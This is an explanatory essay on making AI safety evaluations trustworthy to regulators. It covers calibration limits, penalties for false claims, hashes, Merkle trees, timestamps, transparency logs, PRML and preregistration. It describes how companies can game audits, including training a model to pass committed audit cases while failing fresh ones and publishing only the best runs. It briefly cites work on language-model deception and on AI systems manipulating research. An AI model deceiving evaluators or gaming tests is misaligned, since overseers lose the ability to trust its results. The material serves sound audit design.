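A company that alters results will mostly alter bad ones, so the amount of distortion depends on the true results, which are what the reader wants to find out. A counterexample by Singh (2026), in *Nous*, shows how much this can conceal. Singh studies how AI agents keep their memory of changing facts, such as a customer's preferred hotel area, up to date from reports that may be wrong. Singh asks when such reports can show that a new rule for updating the memory is better than the old one. The errors in this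 setting are noise, and Singh says that the method does not protect against unrestricted adversaries, but the arithmetic of the counterexample holds whatever causes the errors.

In terms of safety tests, imagine two equally common families of models, A and B. In one possible world, 80% of the A models and 20% of the B models are dangerous. In the other world, the figures are reversed. The test's error rates depend on which family is riskier:

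| | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | All models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier family (80% dangerous) | 60% | 10% | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% |
| Safer family (20% dangerous) | 90% | 40% | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% |

The regulator sees half of each family flagged in both worlds, so she can never learn which world she is in from more reports of the same kind. If she treats A as the dangerous family, she will classify 80% of models correctly in one world and 20% in the other. Both problems arise even though the test flags dangerous models more often than safe ones in both families.

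Checking how a random sample of A models really turned out would settle the question, and so would an assurance that the test has the same error rates in both families. Singh's positive results rely on the second, but allow some departure from it. In a simulated navigation task, the approved improvements over a rule that always gave the same answer remained certified only if the error pattern departed from the assumed one by no more than 3% to 5%, depending on the run. Singh notes that the size of the departure cannot be determined from the reports alone, so the limit needs support from elsewhere, as does the tampering probability t.

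### Calibration without knowledge or candour

A long, well-calibrated record doesn't prove to a regulator that an assessor is honest, or even that the assessor knows anything. Foster and Hart (2023) describe a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day, yet both have perfect calibration scores.

The second forecaster had to know the average, but Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing it. Their method chooses forecasts partly at random, and these are almost certain to become calibrated in the long run, even if an opponent chooses each day's weather after seeing all the earlier forecasts.

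In their 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra prove a slightly weaker version by treating forecasting as a game. If the opponent first announces the odds that will decide each day's weather, the forecaster can calculate the chance of rain and round it to the nearest multiple of 1/k. Over a long enough period, this keeps the expected calibration score to at most 1/k. Since this works against any announced strategy, the minimax theorem for zero-sum games implies that one randomised strategy does as well when the opponent announces nothing. The forecaster must randomise because an opponent who could predict the forecasts could make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

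Other tests have the same weakness. Alvaro Sandroni proved that if a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of periods and has, say, at least a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who knows the true odds, then an ignorant forecaster can also pass it with a probability of 95%. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones.

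Lance Fortnow and Vohra got around this result by designing a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on ordinary computers. Comparing two forecasters can also reveal which one is informed, provided that one of them is. Regulators therefore have good reason to pay for a second, independent assessor rather than wait for a longer record from the first.

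An assessor who knows the truth can mislead while staying calibrated. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) show that an expert with a stake in the decision can pass a calibration test while merging high and low forecasts into vaguer ones, as long as the average stays right. In their example, the true chance of rain is always either 80% or 20%, but an expert who says 60% or 40% also passes the test.

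This kind of vagueness could do damage in safety reporting. Suppose that 800 of a company's products have a 2% risk of causing an incident and 200 have a 12% risk, and the regulator approves anything below 5%. With truthful reports, she approves the 800, and about 16 cause incidents. If the company instead reports 4% for every product, she approves all 1,000, and about 40 cause incidents. The reports are perfectly calibrated because 4% is also the actual incident rate, so she has no miscalibration to correct. She would need separate results for the two groups to identify the riskier products.

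### Making false claims expensive

Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, ask what happens when a self-interested sender is penalized for claims that differ from the truth, perhaps through a damaged reputation. Their example is the property website Redfin, which labelled homes "hot" if it estimated at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya followed 2,150 hot homes in Cook County, Illinois, and found that 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time.

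One of their examples translates easily into product approval. Suppose a quarter of products are safe. The regulator gains one unit by approving a safe product and loses one by approving a dangerous one, while the company wants every product approved. If false claims carry no penalty, the company will say whatever wins approval, so the regulator ignores its claims and approves nothing.

Suppose the company now incurs a penalty of λ times the average gap between its claims and the truth. In the company's best equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own), it puts all the safe products and a third of the dangerous ones into a promising group. It says that each product in this group has a 50% chance of being safe, which is true of the group, and admits that the rest are dangerous. The regulator expects neither gain nor loss from approving products in the promising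 group, and approves a share r of them.

The company is tempted to add a few more dangerous products to the group. If it adds a fraction ε of all products, it gains rε in approvals. It claims 50% for each added product when the true figure is zero, so the average gap grows by ε/2 and the penalty by λε/2. The company therefore gains nothing overall by cheating as long as r is at most λ/2. When λ is 1, the regulator can approve only half of the group without encouraging cheating, and when λ reaches 2 she can approve all of it.

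The company therefore does better as the penalty rises, because the penalty makes its claims believable. *Truth and Deception* (2026) reports a similar effect in a related model. A higher penalty for lying reduces the sender's bias, and the sender benefits unless a separate penalty for misleading the reader is large.

A third of the dangerous products still win approval, however high the penalty. The company's claim about the promising group is accurate, and it doesn't have to disclose which half is safe. The penalty also depends on someone being able to measure the true frequencies, so a company that can hide incidents faces a low λ even if the legal penalty is high.

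Another equilibrium in Guo and Shmaya's example blurs the distinction between manipulation and honest error. With λ at 1, the company can claim that everything in the promising group is certain to be safe and pay the penalty for exaggerating. The regulator knows that only half are safe but approves them all anyway, since she expects to break even. The company's track record would show that items it rated 100% safe were consistently safe about 50% of the time, as an honest optimist's might. But the company's pattern depends on the penalty and the regulator's response, and if either changed, the company would have reason to change its claims.

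### Whether the error responds to its use

Nobody can observe intent directly, and an honest optimist and a calculating company can leave identical records. To correct an error, the regulator needs to know whether it would change if she used the report differently, not what anyone intended. She can reasonably classify the error as manipulation if it would change in a way that protects somebody's preferred decision, and as miscalibration otherwise.

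A regulator can investigate by experiment whether a company's errors come from manipulation or honest miscalibration. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies forms of deception by language models, advises evaluators to vary incentives and oversight and compare the results. The same method works for companies. Suppose the regulator announces in advance that approval will depend on the company's report for a random half of its products and on separate evidence for the other half. The company then reports a 2% risk for every product. If 8% of the products in each half later cause incidents, the regulator can reasonably treat a reported 2% as 8%. If the rates are instead 13% where approval depended on the report and 3% where it didn't, the overall rate is still 8%, but that figure badly understates the risk when the regulator has to rely on the company's report. A difference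 like this is strong evidence of manipulation. Equal errors are weaker evidence of honesty, because a company that foresees the comparison can distort both halves.

Honest assessors respond to feedback too. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* tracked 14,800 forecasts of US stock returns that chief financial officers made over 12 years. The ranges they gave were far too narrow, but after a return fell outside an officer's range, that officer's later ranges widened considerably. The officers moved towards the truth when events exposed their error, whereas the company that went from 2% to 1% moved further away to keep its approvals. If an honest assessor improves, the regulator will be too cautious until she updates her old correction, but that is a much less dangerous mistake.

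Manipulation doesn't always work. *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?* describes an experiment in which some traders had a stake in what outside observers would forecast from market prices. These traders tried to move prices, but there was no evidence that the observers' forecasts became less accurate. In a market, other informed traders can profit when a price is wrong, whereas usually nobody can bet against a company's report on its own model.

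### Hard cases

Four situations are hard to classify by intent and easier to classify by how the error behaves. They also call for different remedies. One is a track record, and the other is a *commitment*, a step that fixes a choice before anyone knows the result so that others can detect a later change.

An honest assessor may be working from altered records. Suppose a laboratory carefully scores the logs it receives, but the company has already removed the worst episodes. The laboratory doesn't intend to mislead anyone, but the error will grow whenever the company has more to gain, so the regulator should treat it as manipulation. The regulator can't use the laboratory's excellent record on genuine logs to judge its scores on altered ones. A commitment helps a great deal. For example, the testing machine can send the laboratory a hash of each log entry as it is written, before the company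 can edit it. A track record would help only if the company altered the logs at a steady rate and the resulting harm came to light.

Wishful scoring doesn't require intent. A scorer who hopes a model will pass may sincerely decide that none of three doubtful solutions to hacking tasks counts. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists small systematic biases in data analysis, and emphasis on favourable results while technically reporting everything, as signs that an AI system is manipulating research. A hopeful human scorer could easily leave the same signs. If the bias is equally strong in every test, the regulator can use a track record to correct it. If it grows with the importance of the result, as seems likely, it behaves like manipulation, and the regulator also needs a commitment. Fixing the scoring rule before the test removes much of the scorer's freedom, and scorers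 have much less motive to favour a model if they don't know which company made it.

A scoring script that counts any solution taking longer than ten minutes as a failure is a clear case of honest error. It makes the same mistake for every model and client, so running it on answers with known scores will reveal the fault and show how large a correction is needed. A commitment alone would prove only that the laboratory used the same faulty script throughout, but it is still useful because the laboratory can rescore every past test from the preserved script and original logs once it finds the fault. If a company learns about the ten-minute limit and slows its model down during tests, the fault becomes a means of manipulation and the old correction no longer works.

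The hardest of the four is an honest evaluator who doesn't try hard enough to bring out what a model can do. Suppose she gives a model one attempt per task and no extra tools, and it solves three of 40 tasks. Users with months to experiment later get it to solve 12. A record of such gaps is useful, but the gap may be much wider for the next model if that model gains more from tools or repeated attempts. If the evaluator commits to a stated number of attempts, set of tools and hours of work, the regulator can judge the effort, and the evaluator can't stop early just because the first results please the client. Neither remedy ensures that the agreed effort is enough to show what the model can do. If companies also prefer to hire evaluators who find little, those who make less effort will get more of the work, and the error will depend on how regulators use the results, even if every evaluator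 remains honest.

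## Cryptographic commitments that fix a test before its result is known

With a cryptographic commitment, the laboratory publishes a short string that fixes its test plan without revealing it, and shows the plan later. If the laboratory published the plan itself at the start, the company could train its model on the tasks. If it kept the plan private and published nothing, nobody else could tell whether it changed the plan after seeing the results.

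### Committing and opening

A *commitment scheme* has two steps. To commit, the laboratory takes a message m, such as "the model fails if it solves five or more of the 40 tasks", picks a random value r and computes c = Commit(m, r). It publishes c and keeps m and r secret. To open the commitment, it reveals m and r, and anyone can check that Commit(m, r) equals c.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies audits that rely on such schemes and requires the schemes to have two properties. A scheme is *binding* if nobody can feasibly produce a commitment that opens to two different messages. This protects the regulator from a laboratory that wants to change its plan. A scheme is *hiding* if c reveals nothing about m. More exactly, if the company knows that the laboratory has committed to one of two messages, seeing c should not help it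 tell which one noticeably better than by tossing a coin. This protects the laboratory from a company that wants to see the plan early.

### A hash and a salt

A plain hash is binding because finding two messages with the same SHA-256 hash takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts by the best known general method, far more than any computer could make. But it may not hide the message.

Suppose the laboratory's threshold is a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100, and the laboratory publishes only the SHA-256 hash of that number, which begins 4a44dc15. The company can hash all 101 possible values on a laptop in a fraction of a second, and it finds that "10" gives the published hash.

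The usual fix is a *salt*, a long random string that the laboratory puts in front of the message before hashing:

c = SHA-256(salt ‖ message)

The sign ‖ means "followed by". If the salt has 256 random bits, the company would have to try 2²⁵⁶ salts for each of the 101 percentages. A 20-bit salt is too short because it leaves only about 106 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. The laboratory also needs a new salt for each commitment, since opening a commitment reveals its salt.

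The salt must also have a fixed length, or the scheme is no longer binding. If the hashed string ends in "15" and nobody has agreed on the salt's length, the laboratory can claim either a threshold of 15 or a threshold of 5 with a salt ending in 1.

Guessable messages are a common problem. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a public directory where people look up each other's encryption keys by email address. Hashing the addresses would not have kept them private, because an outsider could hash likely addresses and look for matches. A salt would not have helped either, because other people had to be able to find the entries. Valsorda instead used a kind of hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute.

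### Pedersen commitments

Torben Pedersen published a different scheme in 1991, based on arithmetic instead of hashing. Everyone agrees on two public numbers, g and h, and the committer computes

c = gᵐ × hʳ

keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. A toy version with g = 2, h = 3 and the prime 23 shows how it works. To commit to m = 5, the laboratory picks r = 7, and 2⁵ × 3⁷ leaves a remainder of 18. But 2⁴ × 3³ also leaves 18, so the commitment could equally contain a 4. In fact every value from 0 to 10 fits, each with exactly one r. Not even unlimited computing power could therefore reveal which value the laboratory chose.

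In the toy version, the laboratory could cheat by opening its commitment to 5 as a 4. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, finding that second opening would require solving the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody can do efficiently on ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could solve it, so the commitment would no longer bind the laboratory to its original value, though it would still hide that value until opened.

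Multiplying two Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their messages. A company could therefore commit to the number of harmful answers in each of ten batches and later open only the total. The regulator could check that the total matches the ten commitments without learning the count for any batch.

### Opening one record among eight

The laboratory may want to commit to many records at once and reveal only some of them. It could publish a separate commitment for each, but a *Merkle tree* does the job with a single string. The laboratory first hashes each record with its own salt. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and continues until one hash, the *root*, is left:

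```
                         root
                 /                  \
            H1234                    H5678
           /     \                  /     \
        H12       H34            H56       H78
       /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
      H1   H2   H3   H4        H5   H6   H7   H8
```

Here H6 is the hash of record 6 and its salt, and H56 is the hash of H5 followed by H6. The laboratory publishes only the root. To open record 6, it gives the regulator the record, its salt and three hashes: H5, H78 and H1234. She computes H6 from the record and salt, combines it with H5 to get H56, combines that with H78 to get H5678, and combines H1234 with the result to get the root. If her root matches the published one, record 6 was in the tree and nobody has changed it.

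She learns nothing about the other seven records, as long as they are salted. If record 5 contained only "solved" or "not solved" and had no salt, she could find out which by hashing both and comparing the results with H5. The number of extra hashes grows slowly, from three for eight records to 20 for a million.

### A week-long test

Suppose the laboratory has written 400 network-intrusion tasks and will use 40 of them. As before, the model fails the test if it solves five or more.

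On Monday, the company commits to the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), standing instructions, safety filters and randomness setting. This exposes any later switch to another version. The company must commit before seeing any tasks, because otherwise it could build a model to fit them.

Luck and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary insurer that must prove its claims model is accurate but would rather deny claims. The insurer takes the audit cases with their correct answers, surrounds each with slightly altered copies labelled "deny", and trains a model on all of them. In experiments, this kind of attack produced a model that scored over 99% on the audit cases and under 30% on fresh cases of the same type. The cryptographic checks still passed because the provider had trained the committed model on the committed data. Six of the nine published certification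 schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. Most of the experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, but the attack also worked in preliminary tests on neural networks.

Luck and colleagues recommend committing to the model first, then drawing fresh test data, then proving the result. With 10,000 fresh cases, a model whose true error rate is more than four percentage points above the limit has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing.

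On Tuesday, the laboratory commits to the root of a Merkle tree of all 400 tasks, the scoring code, the threshold and the number of attempts per task. This exposes any later change to the rules. If the laboratory committed after the run, it could see seven solved tasks and set the threshold at eight, and the commitment would still verify. Monday's and Tuesday's steps could be swapped, as long as the tasks stay secret until the company has committed. No commitment can prove that the tasks stayed secret, because an employee of the laboratory could have emailed them to the company the week before.

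At noon on Wednesday, 40 of the 400 tasks are selected using a public *randomness beacon*, a service run by some institutions that publishes an unpredictable number at fixed times. The plan can state in advance which number to use and how to turn it into a selection, which stops anyone from choosing the tasks by hand. If the model can solve 70 of the 400 tasks, a laboratory that wanted it to pass could pick 40 from the other 330 and guarantee a pass. A random selection contains seven solvable tasks on average and gives a pass about 13% of the time.

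The random number that selects the 40 test tasks must come out after the company has committed to its model and the laboratory to its task list. If the laboratory knew the number earlier, it could arrange the list so that the selection fell on tasks the model can't do. If the company knew both the number and the tasks earlier, it could tune the model to those 40. Without a public randomness beacon, the company and the laboratory can each commit to a random number, then open both and add them. Whoever opens second can work out the result first and refuse to continue, so the plan should treat a refusal by the company as a failed test.

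The model attempts the tasks on Thursday, and the testing machine commits to each transcript before anyone scores it. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) describes a suitable *hash chain*, in which each link is the hash of the previous link followed by the new record. Changing or removing an early record changes every later link, so publishing the last link fixes the whole sequence. Kao, who works for a company that develops such systems, proves that finding two different sequences with the same final link would require finding a collision in the hash function. The theorems don't cover whether the hashes keep the records secret, and the method hashes records without salts, so guessable records still need salts.

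If scoring came first, someone who knew that the model had solved seven tasks could cut the last lines from three successful transcripts and commit to the shortened versions. Committing before scoring exposes any such edit, but not one made on the testing machine before the hash leaves it. Proving that Monday's model wrote the transcripts takes a separate kind of evidence.

On Friday, the laboratory scores the transcripts, and both sides open their commitments to the regulator. She repeats the random selection, checks the 40 tasks against the Merkle root, recomputes the hash chain and runs the committed scoring code herself. If she gets seven solved tasks and the laboratory reported four, she knows something went wrong after Thursday. If the scoring code had been opened earlier, the company could have adjusted the model's answers to suit the code's quirks. The weights are valuable secrets,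 so an inspector can hash them on the company's premises instead of taking a copy.

The laboratory opens only the 40 tasks it used and keeps the other 360 secret. A later test should draw only from those 360, since Luck and colleagues warn against reusing test data that a model's owner has seen.

An ordinary server can hash a terabyte of weights in well under an hour. Keeping everything unchanged is a greater burden, because if the company fixes a bug on Thursday, the week starts again. Both sides must also keep their salts, because a party that has lost its salt can't open its commitment, and the regulator can't distinguish this from a refusal.

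### Trusted timestamps

The order of these steps matters only if the regulator can verify it, and a date typed by the company or the laboratory could be false. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually called RFC 3161, specifies a standard method. The laboratory sends a hash of the document to an independent timestamping authority. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, signs the result and sends it back as a *token*. The authority never sees the document, and the standard forbids it from examining the hash except to check its type and length.

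A token shows that the data existed by the stated time, but they may be much older. To show that the data are no older than a certain time, their maker can include a number that nobody could have known before then. If the first link of Thursday's hash chain includes the random number from noon on Wednesday, nobody can have built the chain before that time.

Clocks also have limited accuracy. If two tokens are each accurate to within one second, their order is certain only if their times differ by more than two seconds or the authority guarantees the order of its tokens. Leaving a day between steps avoids the problem. A dishonest authority that signs a false time is harder to deal with, but the laboratory can reduce the risk by getting tokens from several unrelated authorities.

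### Transparency logs and split views

A *transparency log* is a public list whose host can add entries but can't remove any without being detected. The entries form a Merkle tree. From time to time the host signs a *checkpoint* containing the number of entries and the current root. The host can prove that an entry is in the log by supplying the neighbouring hashes, as the laboratory did for record 6. A similar proof shows that a later checkpoint extends an earlier one without changing it.

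*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a log for a public agency that uses AI to assess grant applications. Before the evaluation, the agency signs and logs the hashes of its approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software, so it can't later claim that a different rubric applied.

The log helps only if somebody reads it. Valsorda calls these logs "useless without monitoring". For a safety test, a monitor would look for extra plans the same company had registered, or for two plans that seem to describe the same test.

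A dishonest host could still show different readers different histories, which is known as a *split view*. Suppose the company registered two tests in January, abandoned both and registered a third in March. The host could show the regulator a log containing only the March test and show everyone else the full log. Both versions would look append-only, and the regulator's proofs would all be valid.

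Independent *witnesses* make it difficult for the host to show different people conflicting histories of a log. A witness keeps the last checkpoint it signed for the log and signs a new one only if the new one extends it. The regulator accepts a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and she requires 10 signatures. Two conflicting histories would need 20 signatures in total, and honest witnesses sign only one history, so at least five dishonest witnesses would have to sign both. If she required only five signatures, the host could get one history signed by five honest witnesses and the other by five more, without needing a dishonest witness.

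The host can also hide recent entries by serving an old checkpoint, which was accurate when the witnesses signed it. Valsorda's first version of the directory did not guard against this, and the fix was to check the time on the witnesses' signatures.

Having many witnesses adds little protection if one organisation controls them. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 purpose-built devices held by trusted custodians. One team, TrustFabric, runs the network and stakes its reputation on it, and Transparency.dev says that more independent organisations would strengthen it. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a similar counting mistake in a library for checking signatures from Sigstore, a widely used signing project. The library counted log entries instead of separate logs, so one compromised log could satisfy a rule that required several. The developers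 have fixed the error.

Witnesses check only that a log is consistent, so they will sign a checkpoint for a consistent log even if its results are invented.

### PRML, a small working example

PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is a file format for recording, before an AI test runs, what the test must achieve. One person has built and paid for it since April 2026, and most public accounts of it are by that person.

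In *Why ML accuracy numbers are unfalsifiable*, sk8ordie84 describes trying to reproduce a model's published score of 67% on a coding benchmark and getting 54%. The documents didn't show which version of the benchmark the developers had used, or whether 67% was the best of several runs. A PRML manifest has nine required fields: the format version, an identifier, the creation time, the metric, the direction of comparison, the threshold, the dataset with its hash, the random seed and the producer. The user hashes the manifest with SHA-256, gets an RFC 3161 timestamp for the hash and can add it to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. A sealed option publishes only the hash and the timestamps.

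After the test, a program called falsify checks the manifest against the recorded hash and the result against the threshold, then gives one of three verdicts: PASS, FAIL or TAMPERED. In an example from its documentation, the required accuracy is 0.85 and the result is 0.934, which passes. If someone lowers the threshold to 0.80 after locking the manifest, the verdict becomes TAMPERED, even though 0.934 would pass either way. Someone who finds a real mistake, such as mislabelled test items, can add a new manifest that contains the hash of the old one, so both versions stay on record.

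The hardest part of implementing PRML was getting different programs to produce exactly the same bytes. *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML* describes writing the software in Python, JavaScript, Go and Rust. One language wrote a number as 0.000001, another as 1e-6 and a third as 1.0e-06. These are equal but have different hashes, so an honest user who changed software could have received a TAMPERED verdict. PRML now prescribes how to write every number, and any commitment to structured data needs a similar rule.

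A PRML timestamp doesn't prove that a company set its threshold before seeing the result, although the author says of PRML on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, "It proves the bar was locked first." Suppose a company runs a test on Monday and gets 87%, locks a threshold of 85% on Tuesday and publishes the result on Wednesday. The timestamp is genuine and the verdict is PASS, even though the company knew the score when it locked the threshold. The documentation acknowledges that a receipt doesn't show that the run came after the timestamp or that the reported result is true, since whoever ran the test supplies the figure. The author calls the link between the manifest and the run the main remaining technical gap, and wants to spend $13,000 of a planned $30,000 on it. The week-long test narrows this gap by choosing its 40 tasks at random after the commitments are made, so nobody can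 know the score on those tasks when setting the threshold, a protection that PRML lacks because its dataset is fixed.

An assurance firm told the author that its managed assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing. The author considers this a good objection, and the best so far. A regulator who received the plan before the test can rely on her own dated copy, and one who trusts the firm to keep the plan unchanged gains little from a hash. A hash is useful when a customer, court or journalist who wasn't involved wants to check the plan's date years later without relying on the firm or its client.

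So far there is little sign of demand. In May 2026, the author used PRML to register a public target of at least three outside contributors within two weeks. *Lock #2* (sk8ordie84, 2026) reports that nobody came. A check of the registry also found two producers, where the software had been counting eight. By November 2026 nobody else had written an independent implementation. In Manifund's *Independent cryptographic review of PRML*, the author asks donors to pay for a first outside security review. The reviewer would try to open one sealed commitment as two different sets of criteria. The project will go into maintenance mode unless, by 1 February 2027, somebody requires a PRML receipt, pays for work that uses PRML or builds the format into a testing framework. This test replaced a different one due on 1 December 2026, and the author announced the change on the funding page.

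In October 2026, a researcher testing SynthID-Text, a method of watermarking AI-written text, fixed six pass criteria before the main run. The researcher published all 12 outcomes, of which eight met the criteria and four didn't. Readers can check the criteria against the timestamped record, though publishing the failures was the researcher's choice.

### False data and unopened commitments

A commitment fixes whatever data was hashed, even if that data is false. If a company administrator changes a 7 to a 4 before the machine hashes the log, every later check against the hash will confirm the 4. Hashing each entry as the machine writes it leaves less time for such edits, but the regulator still has to check some of the data by other means.

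A laboratory can also make many commitments and open only the convenient one. For example, it could seal three plans, with thresholds of five, eight and 12. When the model solves seven tasks, the laboratory opens the plan with a threshold of eight and doesn't mention the others. Each commitment is binding and has a genuine timestamp. Nobody can detect the selection from an RFC 3161 token, because the standard forbids the timestamping authority from naming the requester in it.

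Companies can do the same with whole tests. Suppose the company registers ten honestly run tests, with the same error rates as before, and opens only one that the model passed. A dangerous model, which passes each test 10% of the time, has a 65% chance of passing at least one, and a safe model is almost certain to pass at least one. The pass should therefore lower the regulator's estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to only 14%, whereas a pass on a single test with nothing hidden would lower it to 2.6%.

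First Proof, a group of research problems that 11 mathematicians set for AI systems in February 2026, shows how sealing one part of a test leaves the rest open. The mathematicians uploaded encrypted proofs that would decrypt just before midnight on 13 February, as Scientific American reported, so they could not adjust their answers to suit the entries. Sealing the answers did not limit how many times an entrant could try. Readers know only from OpenAI's own disclosure, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, as selected by people. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes sealed AI exams whose organisers would publish a hash of the encrypted tasks, and it warns that the same loophole would remain.

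The remedy is to make commitments countable. The regulator can accept only one plan per test, submitted before the tasks become available. *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML* suggests that an outside registrar could issue numbered identifiers in sequence, so that a company that publishes numbers 1, 2 and 5 has to explain what happened to 3 and 4. There are valid explanations, such as a power cut halfway through a run, but a company could also make one up.

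*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) sets out a way to audit AI research agents in which every audit that is started uses up part of a fixed error budget, even if nobody finishes it. Suppose the regulator will tolerate at most a 10% chance that a dangerous model ever passes, and allows five attempts. She can make each attempt strict enough that a dangerous model passes only 2% of the time. If the company abandons its third attempt, it has still used that 2%, and only two attempts remain. The company can practise privately on similar tasks as often as it likes, but it can't see the laboratory's tasks without using up an attempt.

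## Preregistration, custody and auditor independence as procedural commitments

A hash can show that nobody has changed a test plan, but it can't make a company write one, reveal hidden test runs or stop the company from hiring the most lenient laboratory. Regulators, journals and courts deal with those problems through rules about who must do what, and in what order. Medicine and environmental regulation have used such rules long enough for researchers to measure how well they work.

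### Preregistration

*Preregistration* means filing the test plan and pass criterion with an independent registry that dates the entry, before running the test. In the example of the 40 intrusion tasks, the laboratory would file its scoring rules, number of attempts and threshold, so that others could detect any later change. The regulator must still trust the registry to date its entries honestly and the laboratory not to have run the test before filing.

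The best-known evidence on preregistration comes from heart medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Researchers had registered all 25 of the trials published in 2000 or later in advance, but none of the 30 published earlier. Registration required them to name a primary outcome, the one measure that would decide whether the trial succeeded. The treatment showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 earlier trials (57%) and two of the 25 later ones (8%).

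Kaplan and Irvin also found that some other cardiovascular measure improved significantly in 12 of the 25 later trials. If the researchers had been free to choose their outcome and had counted those trials as successes, the success rate would have been 48% to 56%, depending on how many of the two real successes are among the 12. That is close to the old 57%, which suggests that many earlier successes may have come from choosing the outcome afterwards.

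The study can't prove that registration caused the fall, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge, because other things changed between the two periods it compares. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to show an added benefit, and the NHLBI took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials.

Direct comparisons of registered and unregistered studies are less encouraging. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, possibly because companies registered the trials they expected to go well. *Preregistration in practice* compared preregistered and non-preregistered psychology studies and, contrary to its hypothesis, did not find fewer positive results among the preregistered ones. The preregistered studies did have larger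 samples, and their researchers more often calculated in advance how much data they needed.

A stricter form of preregistration, the *registered report*, seems to do better. A journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper before anyone collects the data, so publication doesn't depend on a positive result. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, registered reports tend to contain fewer positive findings than ordinary papers. It also describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour, and no lower on any of 19 criteria. A regulator could do the same by fixing the laboratory's fee and guaranteeing publication before the test, whatever the result.

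### Checking the report against the plan

A registered plan does little good if nobody compares it with the published results. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *COMPare* for every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that allows researchers to change their planned outcomes as long as they disclose the change.

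Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that broke the standard. The researchers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes they had promised and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new. Checking a single trial took between one and seven hours.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed most of the letters it received, after an average of 150 days. The team deliberately did not judge motives, so the study doesn't show how many of the changes made a treatment look better. But a public registry and a published standard were not enough to make researchers report what they had promised. The rules for a safety test should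 therefore name the person who compares the report with the plan and state what happens if the two differ.

### Publishing every run

As in the example of the ten registered tests, a company that runs a test honestly ten times and publishes only the best result can show a pass for a dangerous model 65% of the time. The table shows the effect of other numbers of runs, assuming the same error rates and 20% starting risk.

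| Runs made, with only the best published | Chance that a dangerous model shows a pass | Likelihood ratio of the pass | Risk after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 27% | 3.7 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 | 14.0% |
| 27 | 94% | 1.06 | 19.1% |

If the company publishes only the best of ten untampered runs, hiding the other nine weakens a pass about as much as a tampering probability of 0.61 would, and leaves it nearly worthless as evidence. Publishing all ten would make the evidence nearly conclusive, because a dangerous model will typically pass one run and fail nine, and a safe model has about a one in 50 billion chance of doing so badly. A regulator who doesn't know how many runs there were can't tell which row of the table applies.

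The last row uses the number of private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. The Arena shows users two anonymous answers to the same question and ranks models by the answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that the Arena's organisers let a few developers test many variants in private and publish only the best score. Google had ten private variants in the first three months of 2025, while academic laboratories had none.

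To measure how much this helped, the researchers entered one model twice under different names. The identical copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was probably due to chance, but a developer who could withdraw the lower score would still have gained those four places. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The experiment covered only two pairs, and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. But withdrawing lower scores does raise a developer's result on average, because the best of several noisy scores is on average higher than a single one.

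The researchers want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time per developer. These rules prevent selective reporting only if someone outside the developer can count the runs. The Arena can, because every variant runs on its site. A developer with its own copy of a test can run it 100 times in private, and the public must trust its count.

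### Sealed test sets and chain of custody

A third party can prevent private runs by holding the test tasks and revealing them only when the test begins. With this *sealed test set*, the company can't practise on the tasks or train its model on the answers. Training on similar material can also raise scores a great deal. In an experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, raising the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a closely related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

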